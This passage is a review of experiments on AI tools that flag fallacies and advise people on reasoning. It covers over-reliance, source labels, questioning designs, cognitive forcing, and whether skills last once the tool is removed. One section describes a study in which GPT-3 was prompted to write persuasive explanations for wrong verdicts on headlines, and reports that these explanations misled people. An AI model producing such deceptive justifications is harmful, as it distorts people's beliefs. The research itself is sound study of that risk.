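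Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions the model would get wrong so that nobody could defend following its answers as sensible delegation. But the participants did not know the model would be wrong. A person who cannot remember a uniform may reasonably suppose that a computer can look it up, and if she is 75% sure of its answer, she should bet 10 cents on it. The participants erred more in being too confident than in deciding to answer.

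"I can't tell" is often the right response to a possible fallacy, and it may be right for the parent's message about the iPhone. If flags work like the advice in these experiments, readers will be less willing to give that response. Film details are an extreme case, though, because participants had nothing to examine, while a reader can examine the argument and form some view of it.

### Explanations that support a wrong verdict

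Flags usually come with a reason, which could help readers spot a wrong flag or could make it more convincing. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) tested this on news headlines, collecting 11,780 ratings from 589 people. Participants rated how true a headline was from 1 to 5, received an AI verdict, and could then change their rating. Some saw only "This is true" or "This is false", while others also saw an explanation. To produce the misleading explanations, the researchers had GPT-3, a language model from 2020, complete the words "This is true because" for false headlines and "This is false because" for true ones.

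A wrong verdict without an explanation raised belief in false headlines by about 0.7 points and lowered belief in true ones by about 1.7. Adding an explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.3 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.7, making both effects over 40% larger. People who did well on puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem were not significantly better protected.

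Danry and colleagues also found that misleading explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. They had not planned this comparison, and the difference may arise because people already lean towards believing true headlines and doubting false ones, which leaves honest explanations less room to change their ratings. The comparison with verdicts given without explanations is therefore better evidence that explanations mislead.

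The researchers also separated logically valid explanations from invalid ones. An explanation is valid if the verdict has to be right whenever the stated reasons are true. Suppose a system calls a headline about a closed bridge false. "The bridge has been open all week" would be a valid explanation, even if it is untrue. "The newspaper has misreported closures before" would be invalid, because even if that is true, the newspaper may be right this time.

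When headlines were false, invalid explanations were less persuasive than valid ones, with belief ratings about 0.35 points lower. For true headlines, the difference was not statistically significant, and Danry and colleagues conclude that misleading explanations reduce belief in true headlines whether or not their logic is valid. That conclusion is doubtful, because the estimated difference was 0.31 points, almost as large as for false headlines. Belief was again lower with invalid explanations, so they may have done more harm than valid ones. The evidence that noticing bad logic protects people is clear only for false headlines.

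Fallacy tools are also supposed to strengthen this kind of protection. A reader who can spot a gap between a reason and a conclusion can use that skill on the tool's own explanations. But many wrong flags have no such gap because, as with the proof checks described earlier, a label can follow logically from a false rule. One such rule is that any mention of what other people own is an appeal to popularity. To reject a flag based on that rule, Omar has to question the rule itself, which takes some understanding of when popularity matters.

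Unlike flagged arguments, the headlines were claims that most readers could not check without looking something up. The researchers had also selected the explanations for quality, so a typical GPT-3 explanation might have persuaded fewer people, though newer models write more convincingly. Few participants in the Iffy-Or-Not trial read its explanations, so most would have avoided the added effect of a bad explanation, but not the effect of the highlight.

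### Who is supposed to have written it

People's judgements of an argument also depend on where they think it came from. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, gave 505 people a brief introduction to fallacies and asked each to rate the logic of 32 news comments from the CoCoLoFa collection, half of which contained a fallacy. All groups saw the same kinds of comments, but depending on the group, these were labelled as written by a human, an AI, a human with AI assistance or an AI with human assistance. One group saw no label.

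People rated the logic of fallacious comments at 2.4 on a scale from 1 to 5 when there was no label, and at 2.5 when the label said an AI had written them. The rating was 3.35 when the label named a human as the author, and almost the same when it named a human with AI assistance. Ratings of sound comments were similar in every group, averaging 3.8, so a human label reduced the gap between sound and fallacious comments from about 1.4 points to about 0.5. People who saw the human labels also finished about three minutes sooner, which suggests that they read less critically. Three language models given the same labels were not noticeably more lenient towards human authors.

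People rated unlabelled comments much the same as those attributed to AI, which is puzzling because one would expect them to assume that a human wrote the unlabelled ones. Perhaps an explicit human label made people think of a person they did not want to judge harshly. The experiment shows that a few words about the source can change how people judge reasoning, even just after a lesson on fallacies.

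However, the labels named the comment's author, and participants saw no flags, so the results apply to flagging only indirectly. If readers are more charitable to human writers, they might reject correct flags on a neighbour's post but accept the same flags on a chatbot's text. Nahar and colleagues did not test whether readers would accept a flag more readily from an AI system than from a teacher.

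Fabio, Rantuccio and Bruno (2026), in *The ChatGPT source cue shapes answer acceptance in a reasoning task*, address this question more directly because they labelled the source of the advice. They showed 103 people answers to 30 problems, attributed either to ChatGPT or to a "computer", and asked whether each answer was correct. People accepted 68% of the answers attributed to ChatGPT and 63% of those attributed to a computer. But the difference was clear only for simple sums, where all the answers were correct. For puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem, the label made no significant difference to how often people accepted right or wrong answers, or to how well they distinguished between the two.

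This counts somewhat against the idea that people accept bad reasoning just because it carries the name of a well-known AI system. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, the chatbot also gave an explanation and saved people the work of solving the puzzle, and either could have mattered more than its name. But Fabio and colleagues compared two machines, and many people expect a computer to be good at arithmetic. To test whether the source of a flag affects how readers respond, a study would need to show them the same flags, some of them wrong, and attribute them to an AI system, a teacher or nobody.

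### Passages without a flag

Most of a page carries no flags, so missing flags could matter more than wrong ones. The closest evidence comes from warnings on false news. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Gordon Pennycook, Adam Bear, Evan Collins and David Rand showed more than 5,000 people true and false headlines. Some participants saw some of the false headlines marked as disputed by fact-checkers. Compared with people who saw no warnings, they believed the marked headlines somewhat less but rated the unmarked false headlines as more accurate.

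A second experiment asked people which headlines they would consider sharing and found the same pattern. When the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified, the effect disappeared and even reversed slightly. Readers could then tell that unmarked headlines had not been checked, whereas before they might have assumed that those headlines had passed a check.

Pennycook and colleagues point out that the inference can be reasonable. If fact-checkers examine many headlines and mark the false ones, a missing mark is some evidence that a headline is true. The same holds for fallacy flags. In the earlier example of a page where one passage in ten is fallacious, about 98% of the unmarked passages were sound, so a reader is right to trust them a little more than she did before.

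How much more she should trust the unmarked passages depends on which types of fallacy the tool looks for. Suppose half the fallacies on the page are of types it doesn't look for, and it flags these no more often than it flags sound passages. Then only 94% of the unmarked passages are sound, and about five fallacies in every 100 passages go unmarked instead of one or two.

Readers of flagged pages could make a further mistake that did not arise with the headlines, by inferring that a claim is true because it contains no reasoning error. This is the reverse of the fallacy fallacy. Unlike a fact-checker's warning, a fallacy flag concerns reasoning rather than truth, and many sentences in a news article contain no argument. If an article gives the wrong date for an election, even a perfect fallacy detector would not mark it, and a reader could take the missing flag as a sign that the date is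 right.

Whether readers do this is still unknown, because the trials of fallacy-flagging tools described earlier include no results on how people judged the passages a tool missed. To test this, researchers could plant a fallacy and a factual error in an article, leave both unmarked, and correctly flag several other passages. If people noticed the planted errors less often than readers who saw the same article without flags, the flags would have caused errors of omission.

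## Experiments comparing questions, highlights and delayed answers

A tool can highlight a suspected fallacy, ask a question about it, or show nothing until the reader has judged the sentence. Designers who worry that readers will defer to the tool tend to favour questions and delays, because these leave more of the thinking to the reader. Few experiments have compared the designs, and most of those used tasks other than finding fallacies.

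### Asking instead of telling

In the closest test, a 2023 experiment, Danry and colleagues asked 204 people to judge whether statements on divisive social issues were logically valid. Some people had no help, some saw an AI system's explanation, and some saw the same information as a question. Business Digest's *Don't believe everything AI tells you!* gives the example of a statement that violent video games cause aggression, because one player stabbed another after losing at Counter-Strike. The question version was whether one aggressive player means that anyone who plays violent games will be aggressive. Readers can skip or accept an explanation without much thought, but to answer the question they have to compare the evidence with the claim.

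People who saw questions recognised flawed statements significantly more often than people with no help, and more often than people who saw explanations. According to Business Digest, half the participants thought the video-game argument was logical, while 70% of those who saw the question spotted the flaw. It is unclear whether the people in the first figure had an explanation or no help. If each group had 68 people, a 20-point difference on a single statement could reflect a true difference of about 4 to 36 points, so the example is only a rough guide to the size of the effect.

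The AI system in this experiment was always right. Anyone who followed its explanations would have judged every flawed statement correctly, so the people who saw explanations must have ignored, misread or rejected some of them. Questions therefore reduced under-reliance. The experiment could not show whether they also reduce over-reliance, because the AI never gave wrong advice. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) explains differently why telling is worse than asking, citing evidence that people go along with a system that tells them things because it sounds knowledgeable. Some participants may well have done that, but in this experiment it would have raised their scores.

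The headline of Heikkilä's article *A chatbot that asks questions* goes further and suggests that questions could help people catch the chatbot's own errors. To test that, researchers would need to include questions that rest on a mistake. For the sound argument about online shopping in remote areas, a mistaken tool might ask, "If shops deliver to remote areas, does it follow that everyone there can afford the goods?" The answer is no, but that claim isn't part of the argument, so a reader who answers correctly might still reject a good argument.

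The video-game question has a milder form of this fault. Violent games could cause aggression without making every player aggressive, just as smoking causes cancer but not in every smoker. One stabbing is poor evidence either way, so the argument is still weak. But a reader who answers "no, not anyone" has refuted a stronger claim than the statement makes, and may not have noticed what is wrong with the evidence.

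Danry and colleagues report a gain for flawed statements, but its value depends on how questions affect people's judgement of sound ones. Suppose, using invented figures, that questions raise the share of flawed arguments people catch from 50% to 70%, but also raise the share of sound arguments they wrongly reject from 20% to 40%. If half the arguments are flawed, people are right 65% of the time with or without questions. If only one in ten is flawed, their accuracy falls from 77% to 61%. Questions that begin "does it follow" could easily make people suspicious of sound arguments as well as flawed ones.

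MIT Media Lab's project page *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking* reports that questions also increased people's desire to check other sources before making up their minds, which may reflect added caution. This is encouraging compared with the experiments on film details, in which AI advice made people much less willing to admit that they did not know. But readers do not need an outside source to see that one stabbing cannot support a claim about violent games in general. Those who want more information may have noticed the gap in the argument, or they may just have become unsure.

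A question can also work as a flag if a tool asks questions only where it detects a fallacy. Ruth would soon learn that a question means "this is wrong" and answer no without thinking. Designers could prevent this by asking about some unflagged passages too, but readers would need more time. On the earlier example page, where the detector flagged 22 of 100 passages, 22 questions at 20 seconds each would take over seven minutes. Adding the same number of questions about unflagged passages would bring the total to nearly fifteen minutes, and many readers would close the tool before then.

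### Answering before the tool does

Another approach, which psychologists call "cognitive forcing", is to make people think before they can use the advice. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three versions in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredients to replace to cut the carbohydrate. In one version, people answered first, then saw the AI system's suggestion and could change their answer. In another, they had to wait for the suggestion, and in the third, they saw it only if they asked. The researchers compared these with two designs that gave a suggestion and an explanation immediately, and with no AI.

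People were less likely to follow wrong suggestions with cognitive forcing than with immediate explanations. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. The benefit was also greater, on average, for people with a high need for cognition, who enjoy effortful thinking. In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments, such people were already better at resisting wrong answers. Forcing may therefore help Omar, who tends to reconsider anyway, more than Ruth.

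Apart from any effect on effort, answering before seeing a fallacy flag makes a reader's judgment independent of the tool's. Her agreement with the tool is then better evidence that the flag is correct than if she had seen it first, and she can spend her time on the arguments where she and the tool differ.

If the parent had to commit first, by marking suspicious sentences before any highlights appeared, she would also practise finding the weak ones. When the tool asks a question, she still has to explain the flaw, but the tool has already picked out the sentence and the doubtful step. Without the tool, she would have to find those herself. One participant in the Iffy-Or-Not trial asked for a switch that would have allowed readers to mark sentences first.

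The drawback is that she would have to judge the whole page, including the sound passages, before getting any help. She might also defend her first answer when the flag was right, and so rely on the AI too little instead of too much. To detect this, researchers need to measure how often people change their answers separately from whether the answers improve. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which is about AI-assisted writing, does this by analysing how often people revise their ratings of AI-written plans separately from how accurate their feedback is. A prompt that made readers change every answer would look effective if researchers measured only revisions.

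Highlights protect people less from wrong AI suggestions when nothing forces them to think for themselves. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared several ways of presenting AI suggestions on tutoring questions, including a bare label, highlighting, written reasoning, and highlighting with reasoning. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestions gave wrong answers significantly more often than people who worked alone. With only a label, experienced tutors got 66% of these questions wrong, and paid participants recruited through the website Prolific got 76% wrong. The Prolific group also did worse than the tutors when the suggestion came with highlighting, with or without written reasoning.

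With reasoning alone, the two groups did not differ significantly. Written reasons may protect inexperienced people better than highlights do, but the researchers would need to compare the conditions directly to show this, because a difference can be significant in one condition and not in another by chance. The tutors' results are clearer. Although they knew the subject better, tutors who saw only a label still went wrong on about two-thirds of the questions that the AI got wrong.

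### Getting people to state the flaw

Some tools withhold their diagnosis until the user has worked it out in conversation. *Critical Inker* (Hugenroth, Danry and Maes, 2026) describes one for people writing argumentative essays. It gives no feedback while they type. When they ask for an analysis, a language model maps each claim and the reasons for it, then checks each connection separately. A chatbot then asks about one suspected flaw at a time, with questions like "how does Y actually support X?", but is instructed not to reveal the flaw. The program attaches a comment to the text only after the writer has put the problem into words, and the comment records what the writer means to fix.

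This design draws on research into self-explanation, in which students who explained material to themselves understood it better than students who were just given it. The chatbot might ask the parent how the other children's phones support buying one for her daughter. If she replied that they matter only because her daughter wants to fit in, the comment would remind her to say so. She would have produced the better argument herself, though the chatbot had told her which part to examine.

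The design depends heavily on the hidden diagnosis being right. Hugenroth and colleagues tested the model behind it, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 100 pairs of sentences, and it judged 87% correctly, compared with 93% for GPT-4.1. If the 87% carried over to essays and the errors were independent, an essay with ten connections between reasons and claims would have about a 75% chance of containing at least one wrong judgement. The sentence pairs also come from a dataset for testing whether one short statement follows from another. Essays contain many reasonable arguments whose conclusions do not strictly follow from their reasons, such as the argument that a man who has not eaten for 12 hours is probably hungry.

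A wrong question that needs a particular answer is harder to dismiss than a wrong highlight. A writer whose sentence is fine has to argue with the chatbot or invent a fault, and the progress bar shows how many issues are unresolved. One person in the pilot complained that the chatbot "asked a question which was answered in the subsequent sentences", but also said that arguing about it had encouraged them to develop the point. This benefits a writer, who can make the essay clearer, more than it benefits someone reading another person's article.

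The pilot had seven participants. Three saw highlighted flaws with explanations, and four used the chatbot. Each wrote a short essay and answered a question about their thinking. One highlight user said the errors were clear enough to learn how to fix them, and another found the display "quite complex". A chatbot user said it "let me think for myself instead of just writing it for me". Nobody scored the essays or the participants' reasoning, so the pilot can't show which version helped more. Hugenroth and colleagues say both versions need further study.

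LFTutor, the tutor that argues with a learner who believes a fallacious text, gives the conversation more structure. It first compares the learner's reply with the record of disagreements, then works out what the reply lacks, then chooses one strategy to address that, leaving refutation until last. Shi and colleagues added a fourth step, in which another language model checks that the tutor's response follows the chosen strategy and stays on the subject. If the response fails either check, the tutor rewrites it.

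When Shi and colleagues removed the final check, the share of simulated dialogues in which the tutor asked adequately for evidence fell from 96% to 55%. When they reversed the order, so that the tutor tried to refute the learner first, it guided the conversation less well and was more likely to use the names of fallacies without explaining them. These tests used language models as students and another model as the judge, so they measure the tutor's behavior, not what people learn from it.

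In the evaluation with people, 20 participants debated sentences from US presidential debates with LFTutor and with an ordinary chatbot, for five to ten rounds each. They rated LFTutor higher for guidance (4.00 against 2.90 out of 5) and for asking for evidence (4.20 against 2.65). They took no test of what they had learned, so it is unknown whether they learned more with LFTutor.

Shi and colleagues count it as a fault when the tutor changes its position, because earlier chatbots gave way to bad arguments. LFTutor held its position in 88% of simulated dialogues, compared with 9% for the basic chatbot. Holding a position is good teaching only if the sentence really is fallacious. The researchers chose sentences that participants had voted logically valid, and trained annotators often disagree about fallacies, so the participants may occasionally have been right. In those cases, a tutor built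 to keep its position could pressure a learner into abandoning the better argument. A fair evaluation would include some sound texts wrongly marked as fallacious, and would reward the tutor for conceding when the learner gave a good reason.

### Criticism that people can take or leave

Sarkar's proposal that AI should act as a provocateur requires less of the user than a tutoring session. *When Copilot Becomes Autopilot* (Sarkar, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype for choosing a shortlist from a spreadsheet. A language model suggests criteria and sorts the rows by them. The program also shows "provocations" beside the criteria. These short texts point out weaknesses, biases and alternatives. If the parent were comparing phones, the program might suggest ranking them by popularity with teenagers, and a provocation might point out that a popular phone may go out of fashion before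 it wears out.

Fallacy flags usually criticise a person's finished argument, whereas these provocations criticise the AI's own suggestions. This could help with over-reliance, because users see the criticism alongside the advice. It might also reassure them too much, since they may assume that the AI's self-criticism covers everything that was wrong. Sarkar and colleagues present the prototype as a way to begin exploring research questions, including where, when and in what form provocations should appear.

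They also discuss a difficulty for every design in this section. The psychologist Daniel Willingham argues that people can't learn critical thinking once and apply it anywhere, because it depends on practice and knowledge of the subject. He allows that general strategies, such as looking at both sides of an issue, make critical thinking more likely. A specific question about iPhones helps the parent with this message, but she may not apply what she learns to an argument about hot tubs. A general question, such as "What would have to be true for this reason to support this conclusion?", applies to both, but she may not know how to answer it. In the Gavriel Salomon experiment that Sarkar cites as evidence of lasting benefit, the computer asked general questions, such as what kind of image readers had formed from the text. That experiment was about reading comprehension, so it gives only modest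 support for asking general questions about fallacies.

People also have to read the questions. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises research suggesting that explanations prevent people from accepting wrong advice only if they make checking it easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. Most flags do neither, because agreeing with a tag takes a second, checking it means rereading the paragraph, and readers who get it wrong seldom find out. The paper also cites a study in which explanations increased trust in both right and wrong suggestions, while clickable sources helped people accept the right ones and reject the wrong ones. For a fallacy flag, the closest equivalent to a source might be the critical questions for that type of argument, with links to the sentences that answer them.

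Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. Iffy-Or-Not offers a short and a longer explanation for each flag. If the same effect occurs with flags, a reader who opens the longer explanation of a wrong flag will be more convinced by the flag, even if she opened the explanation to check it.

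### Training intuition instead

Danry and Maes, who both worked on the experiment on questions, now argue in *Augmenting Intuition* (2026) that prompting people to reflect is not enough. They point out that people make most judgements quickly, before any deliberate reasoning starts. Reflection takes effort, interrups whatever people were doing, and usually happens only when something already feels uncertain or important. A tool that relies on it must compete for attention all day. They would rather improve people's quick judgements, so that a bad argument feels wrong straight away.

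Danry and Maes cite other kinds of expertise as evidence. Radiologists learn to detect abnormalities in a scan within milliseconds, and experienced firefighters recognise a type of situation and act without comparing options. Danry and Maes also cite experiments in which training in logic improved people's later detection of flawed arguments. On this view, a fallacy tool should train people for a limited time, with many short examples and quick feedback, rather than assist them indefinitely.

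Danry and Maes sort existing techniques by whether they prompt reflection or shape intuition, and fallacy tools fit several of their categories. Highlighting a weakness and asking for a revision prompts reflection. Making the weakness stand out cues intuition, and naming it can change how the reader interprets it. Whether a highlight prompts reflection or cues intuition depends largely on the reader. One person may reread the highlighted sentence, while another may judge it by the colour alone. Danry and Maes warn that constant prompts to reflect may tire people or make them dependent on the tool, that people may not know how altered cues are influencing them, and that trained intuitions may not transfer to other subjects.

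Training intuition could also teach people to react to phrases like "experts say", as Singh's detector had learned to do. Danry and Maes suggest making attacks on the person immediately noticeable as a fallacy, but pointing out that a witness has lied under oath before is not a fallacy. Training would therefore have to include many sound arguments that look like fallacies, with reliable feedback on each.

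Everyday flagging shows readers mostly suspected errors, and they don't later find out which flags were wrong. A radiologist, by contrast, can compare a judgement with a biopsy. Someone who reads flagged articles for a year may learn to sense quickly what the tool would flag, which is a different skill from recognising bad arguments. Short training sessions seem more promising than years of exposure to live flags, because the answers in a training set can come from experts who have discussed the hard cases.

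Danry and Maes also imagine tools that combine both approaches. These would track eye movements, skin response and habits in email or documents to predict when a person is about to reason badly. Such a tool could leave Omar alone and interrupt Ruth only when she was likely to go wrong. But it would have to keep a record of each user's weaknesses in reasoning, which would help anyone who wanted to mislead them. Danry and Maes acknowledge this danger and call for transparency and user control. They argue for a research programme but report no experiment of their own, so their paper does not show that such a tool would work.

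### Choices still untested on fallacy flags

Designers often recommend letting readers switch flags on for themselves. Buçinca and colleagues' test of advice on request offers some support for this, but the advice was about meals. Nobody appears to have compared readers who must ask for fallacy flags with readers who see them automatically. Such a comparison would have to count everyone in each group, including people who never asked. If researchers studied only people who, like Omar, chose to ask, the tool would seem better than it is for readers in general.

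It is also unknown whether readers would make good use of a way to dispute flags, such as an "I disagree" button with a space for the reason. In a fact-checking experiment reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), some participants noticed errors in the AI's logic when its explanation did not match the evidence shown beside it. Participants also reported using the explanations less often when the AI was wrong (48% of the time) than when it was right (56%), a small difference in the right direction. Researchers should compare how often readers dispute wrong flags and right ones. If readers disputed both equally often, the button would let them object without making them more accurate.

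The same experiment gives reason to doubt that showing the AI's uncertainty would be an improvement. The researchers expected explanations of that uncertainty to be more useful than other explanations when people decided whether to agree with the AI. The explanations did not differ in the ways they expected, and one participant found some of the AI's output "very contradictory". The numbers can also be confusing. *Show me the evidence* (2026), which describes a similar experiment, includes an example in which the AI judges a claim false with 31% certainty. Many people would wonder whether that means the claim is probably true.

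Another problem with fallacy flags is that the share that are right depends on how common fallacies are on the page. Where fallacies are rare, an accurate tag might have to read "probably not a fallacy". The tool would need a rough estimate of how common fallacies are to state its uncertainty correctly, and with that estimate it would often do better to show a question or leave the passage unmarked.

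*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) provides a design that researchers could adapt. Each participant solved ten questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, which require reasoning similar to the kind fallacy tools check. Participants saw the AI's answer alone, the answer with an explanation by a language model or an expert, or the answer with the AI's probability for each option. The analysis compares two rates: how often people agreed with the AI when it was right, and how often they recovered when it was wrong. To study fallacy flags, researchers could replace the LSAT questions with short arguments, half of them sound, and add one group that sees questions instead of flags and another that answers before seeing the flag. They could then give everyone ten new arguments without the tool.

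## Studies that measure reasoning after the help is removed

To find out whether a tool has improved people's own reasoning, researchers have to test them without it, because a good score with the tool may come mostly from the tool. Experiments such as Shaw and Nave's show how readily people follow an AI system, but not what they learn from it. A few recent studies do test people without the AI. Most of them deal with mathematics or false news, and their results conflict on whether the help left people better or worse off.

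### What a test of lasting skill needs

The final test needs new arguments that are about as hard as the ones people judged at the start, or scores may change even if skill has not. Researchers can control for differences in difficulty by giving half the people one set of arguments first and the other set last, then reversing the order for the other half.

A study also needs a comparison group that does everything except use the AI, with people assigned to groups at random. Without one, even a fall in scores is hard to interpret, because boredom can lower them. Suppose readers who use flags for a month fall from 60% correct to 55%. If people who read the same articles without flags fall to 50%, the flags have helped.

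The delay before the test also matters. People who have just lost a tool may be tired or annoyed, and they may also remember an explanation they read two minutes ago. Either effect could be gone by the next day. But the longer researchers wait, the more people drop out, and if weaker participants leave one group more often than the other, the groups are no longer comparable.

### A month of conversations about the news

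*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, by Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), reports a four-week experiment with 67 people. In weeks 0, 2 and 4, each person judged whether four news images with headlines were real or fake, discussed each one with a chatbot built on GPT-4o, and judged it again. They then judged four new items alone. The chatbot searched the web for the headline, looked for flaws in the image and tried to persuade people of the right answer in up to nine exchanges. The researchers had removed six items that the chatbot misjudged, so it was nearly always right.

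With the chatbot, accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points on average. People changed their answer in 81% of the conversations they started with a wrong answer, and they almost never changed a right one.

On the new items at the end of each session, by contrast, people's unaided accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. Nearly all of the decline was on fakes, where accuracy fell by about 13 points from one session to the next, while accuracy on real items hardly changed. People seem to have become worse at telling real items from fakes. If they had only become more likely to call everything real, their accuracy on real items should have risen.

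Those scores were measured right after the conversations, so they reflect both people's skill and the conversations' immediate effects. The first judgements of each session are a better test of lasting skill, because two weeks had passed since the last conversation. People were 6.8 points less accurate on these judgements in week 4 than in week 0, but the difference was not significant. The true change could plausibly be anything from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7, and accuracy in week 2 was slightly higher than at the start. People may or may not have lost skill, but there is little evidence that they learned much.

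The paper's title ends "but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills", which is a fair description. In the abstract, Rani and colleagues go further and suggest that AI may degrade people's long-term ability. They compare their finding with a report of doctors who, after using AI, got worse at detecting cancer without it. The study's data do not establish a lasting loss.

The main weakness is that the study had no comparison group without AI, as the researchers acknowledge. Sessions lasted about 40 minutes and the unaided items came last, so people may have been tired. But they would have been tired at the end of week 0 too, so tiredness could explain the decline only if it got worse with each session, perhaps because the third was duller than the first. The researchers also spread only 49 items over the three sessions, and the fakes in week 4 may have been harder. A group judging the same items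 on the same schedule without a chatbot would have shown how much of the decline came from boredom or harder fakes.

Of the 105 people recruited, 28 left early, and the researchers excluded 10 more for failing attention checks. They compared each of the remaining 67 with their own earlier performance, so the decline can't come from a change in who was taking part. People who would quit such a study after one session may not show the same decline.

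Many participants thought they were learning. The researchers describe 18 of the 67 as starting out sceptical and gaining confidence in the AI. One of them said in week 0 that the AI had taught them nothing, and in week 4 that it had taught them to check claims against several credible sources. These labels are loose, though, as the researchers quote the same remarks by another participant, who felt "fairly passive" while the chatbot checked the stories, as an example of both growing scepticism and growing dependence.

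The researchers also looked for features of the conversations that correlated with better judgement of fakes. When the chatbot asked guiding questions, people tended to do slightly worse during the conversation (a correlation of −0.18) but better on the unaided items afterwards (0.29). This is weak evidence for designing chatbots to ask questions rather than give verdicts. The researchers tested up to 21 kinds of conversational move, so one could easily appear significant by chance. Guiding questions also occurred in 40 of the 48 cases they analysed, leaving only eight for comparison.

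Cause and effect could also run the other way. Guiding questions correlated even more strongly (0.46) with people's accuracy before the conversations. Rani and colleagues suggest that people had learned from such questions in earlier sessions. But the chatbot argued with people whose first answer was wrong and agreed with those whose first answer was right, so it may have asked accurate people more guiding questions because it had less to correct.

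### Help that takes the place of practice

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with nearly a thousand students in a Turkish high school. In each of four maths sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Some classes practised with a plain chatbot built on GPT-4, some with a version built to tutor, and a no-AI group with only their textbook and notes. The tutoring version had the correct solutions and common mistakes in its instructions, and it gave hints instead of answers.

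Students without AI scored 28% on the practice problems. The plain chatbot raised this to about 42% and the tutoring version to about 65%. On the exam, students who had practised without AI scored 32%, those who had used the tutoring version scored about the same, and those who had used the plain chatbot scored about 27%. The published 17% reduction for the plain chatbot is relative to the 32% score, a drop of about five percentage points.

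The plain chatbot gave the right answer only about half the time, so it might have misled students. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, tests this by matching each exam problem with a similar practice problem. Most of the chatbot's errors were logical ones, and when it made them on a practice problem, its users did not score significantly lower on the matching exam problem. The researchers conclude that students mostly used the chatbot as a "crutch", asking for solutions they should have worked out. The tutoring version both had the solutions and withheld them from students, so the trial cannot show which of these differences protected its users.

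Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found similar losses among adults in three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, people who had used GPT-5 for twelve fraction problems solved 57% of the next three without it, while people who never had it solved 74%. The true effect is probably smaller than this gap, because the researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, and people with GPT-5 could avoid exclusion by copying its answers. The exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people in the no-AI group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, so the study compared nearly everyone in the AI group with the stronger members of the no-AI group.

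In the second experiment, the researchers used an unaided pretest to decide whom to exclude. They also gave the no-AI group a sidebar with worked solutions and removed it before the test, so that both groups lost help. The gap shrank from 17 points to 6 (71% against 77%) but was still significant.

The third experiment is closer to judging arguments because it used reading questions from practice materials for the SAT, an American college admission test. After five questions with GPT-5, people answered 76% of the next three correctly, compared with 89% for people who had worked alone throughout. They also skipped 8% of these questions, while the others skipped 1%. Skipping could account for up to 7 points of the 13-point gap, with the rest due to wrong answers. Giving up matters for fallacies too, since a reader who doesn't examine a sentence can't find the flaw in it.

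People in the second experiment also reported how they had used GPT-5. Those who mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the test problems, while those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about as many as the no-AI group. But people chose for themselves how to use it, and those who reported not using it at all did best, with 89%, so the groups may have differed in ability from the start. They had done about equally well on the pretest, but its three easy problems would not reveal much about their ability.

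Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the AI, without warning them, and the Turkish exam took place in the same session as the practice, so neither study shows how long the losses last. As evidence that the losses can persist, Liu and colleagues cite a randomised trial by André Barcaui (2025), in which undergraduates who had used ChatGPT for coursework later remembered less of it. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) covers eleven quarters of activity on a commercial maths platform and reports that students studied less and learned less after ChatGPT appeared, but it was not a randomised trial.

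In a much larger school trial, reported in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned more than 6,000 middle-school pupils in Tennessee to use a maths platform with or without an AI tutor that avoided giving answers. They tested the pupils about a week later. Some pupils also had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. Copying an answer was little use to them, because they still had to solve the next question themselves.

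Among the pupils under this rule, those with the tutor did about three points better on a question from the first exercise they had practised. The difference was marginally significant, and there was essentially none on the matching question from a topic they had not practised. The gain was small, but about as large as the gain from practising the topic at all. Pupils with the tutor finished fewer questions, but after a mistake they were more likely to get the next attempt right. Oreopoulos and colleagues think the tutor helped pupils learn more from their mistakes. The rule alone increased the number of questions pupils answered correctly during practice but did not clearly raise their later scores.

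### Explanations that address a likely mistake

AI advice can also leave people better at a task, even when the advice includes the answer. A team led by Zana Buçinca, who also led the earlier experiment on cognitive forcing, reports this in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*. The 628 participants chose the best of seven kinds of exercise for fictional people. Everyone answered five questions alone, then fourteen with or without AI, and then five more alone.

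One of the invented people, Natalie, is 62, rarely exercises, and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI recommends pilates. The ordinary explanation lists reasons pilates suits her. The contrasting explanation is that resistance training, which many people would choose, may build more muscle, but pilates does more for flexibility. To predict the common choice, the researchers trained a simple model on the answers of people who had worked without help. They then compared the predicted choice with the recommended exercise on intensity, goals and preferences, and used GPT-4 to turn the differences into a short text.

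On the last five questions, people who had seen contrasting explanations got 47% right, adjusted for their scores on the first five. People who had seen ordinary explanations got 39%, and people without AI got 32%. The contrasting explanations were significantly better than the ordinary ones, which were not significantly better than no AI.

Another group saw contrasts with a randomly chosen exercise and got 41%, hardly more than with ordinary explanations. This suggests that the gain came from addressing the likely mistake, although the gap between 41% and 47% was only marginally significant. A group who answered first and then saw their own answer contrasted with the AI's got only 43%, and they also felt less competent and less free to choose.

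The gain over people without AI may be somewhat inflated. The researchers excluded participants in the AI groups who scored below 20% or kept picking the same exercise, but they do not mention doing so in the no-AI group, which may have kept more careless people. This difference would not affect the comparison between the two kinds of explanation.

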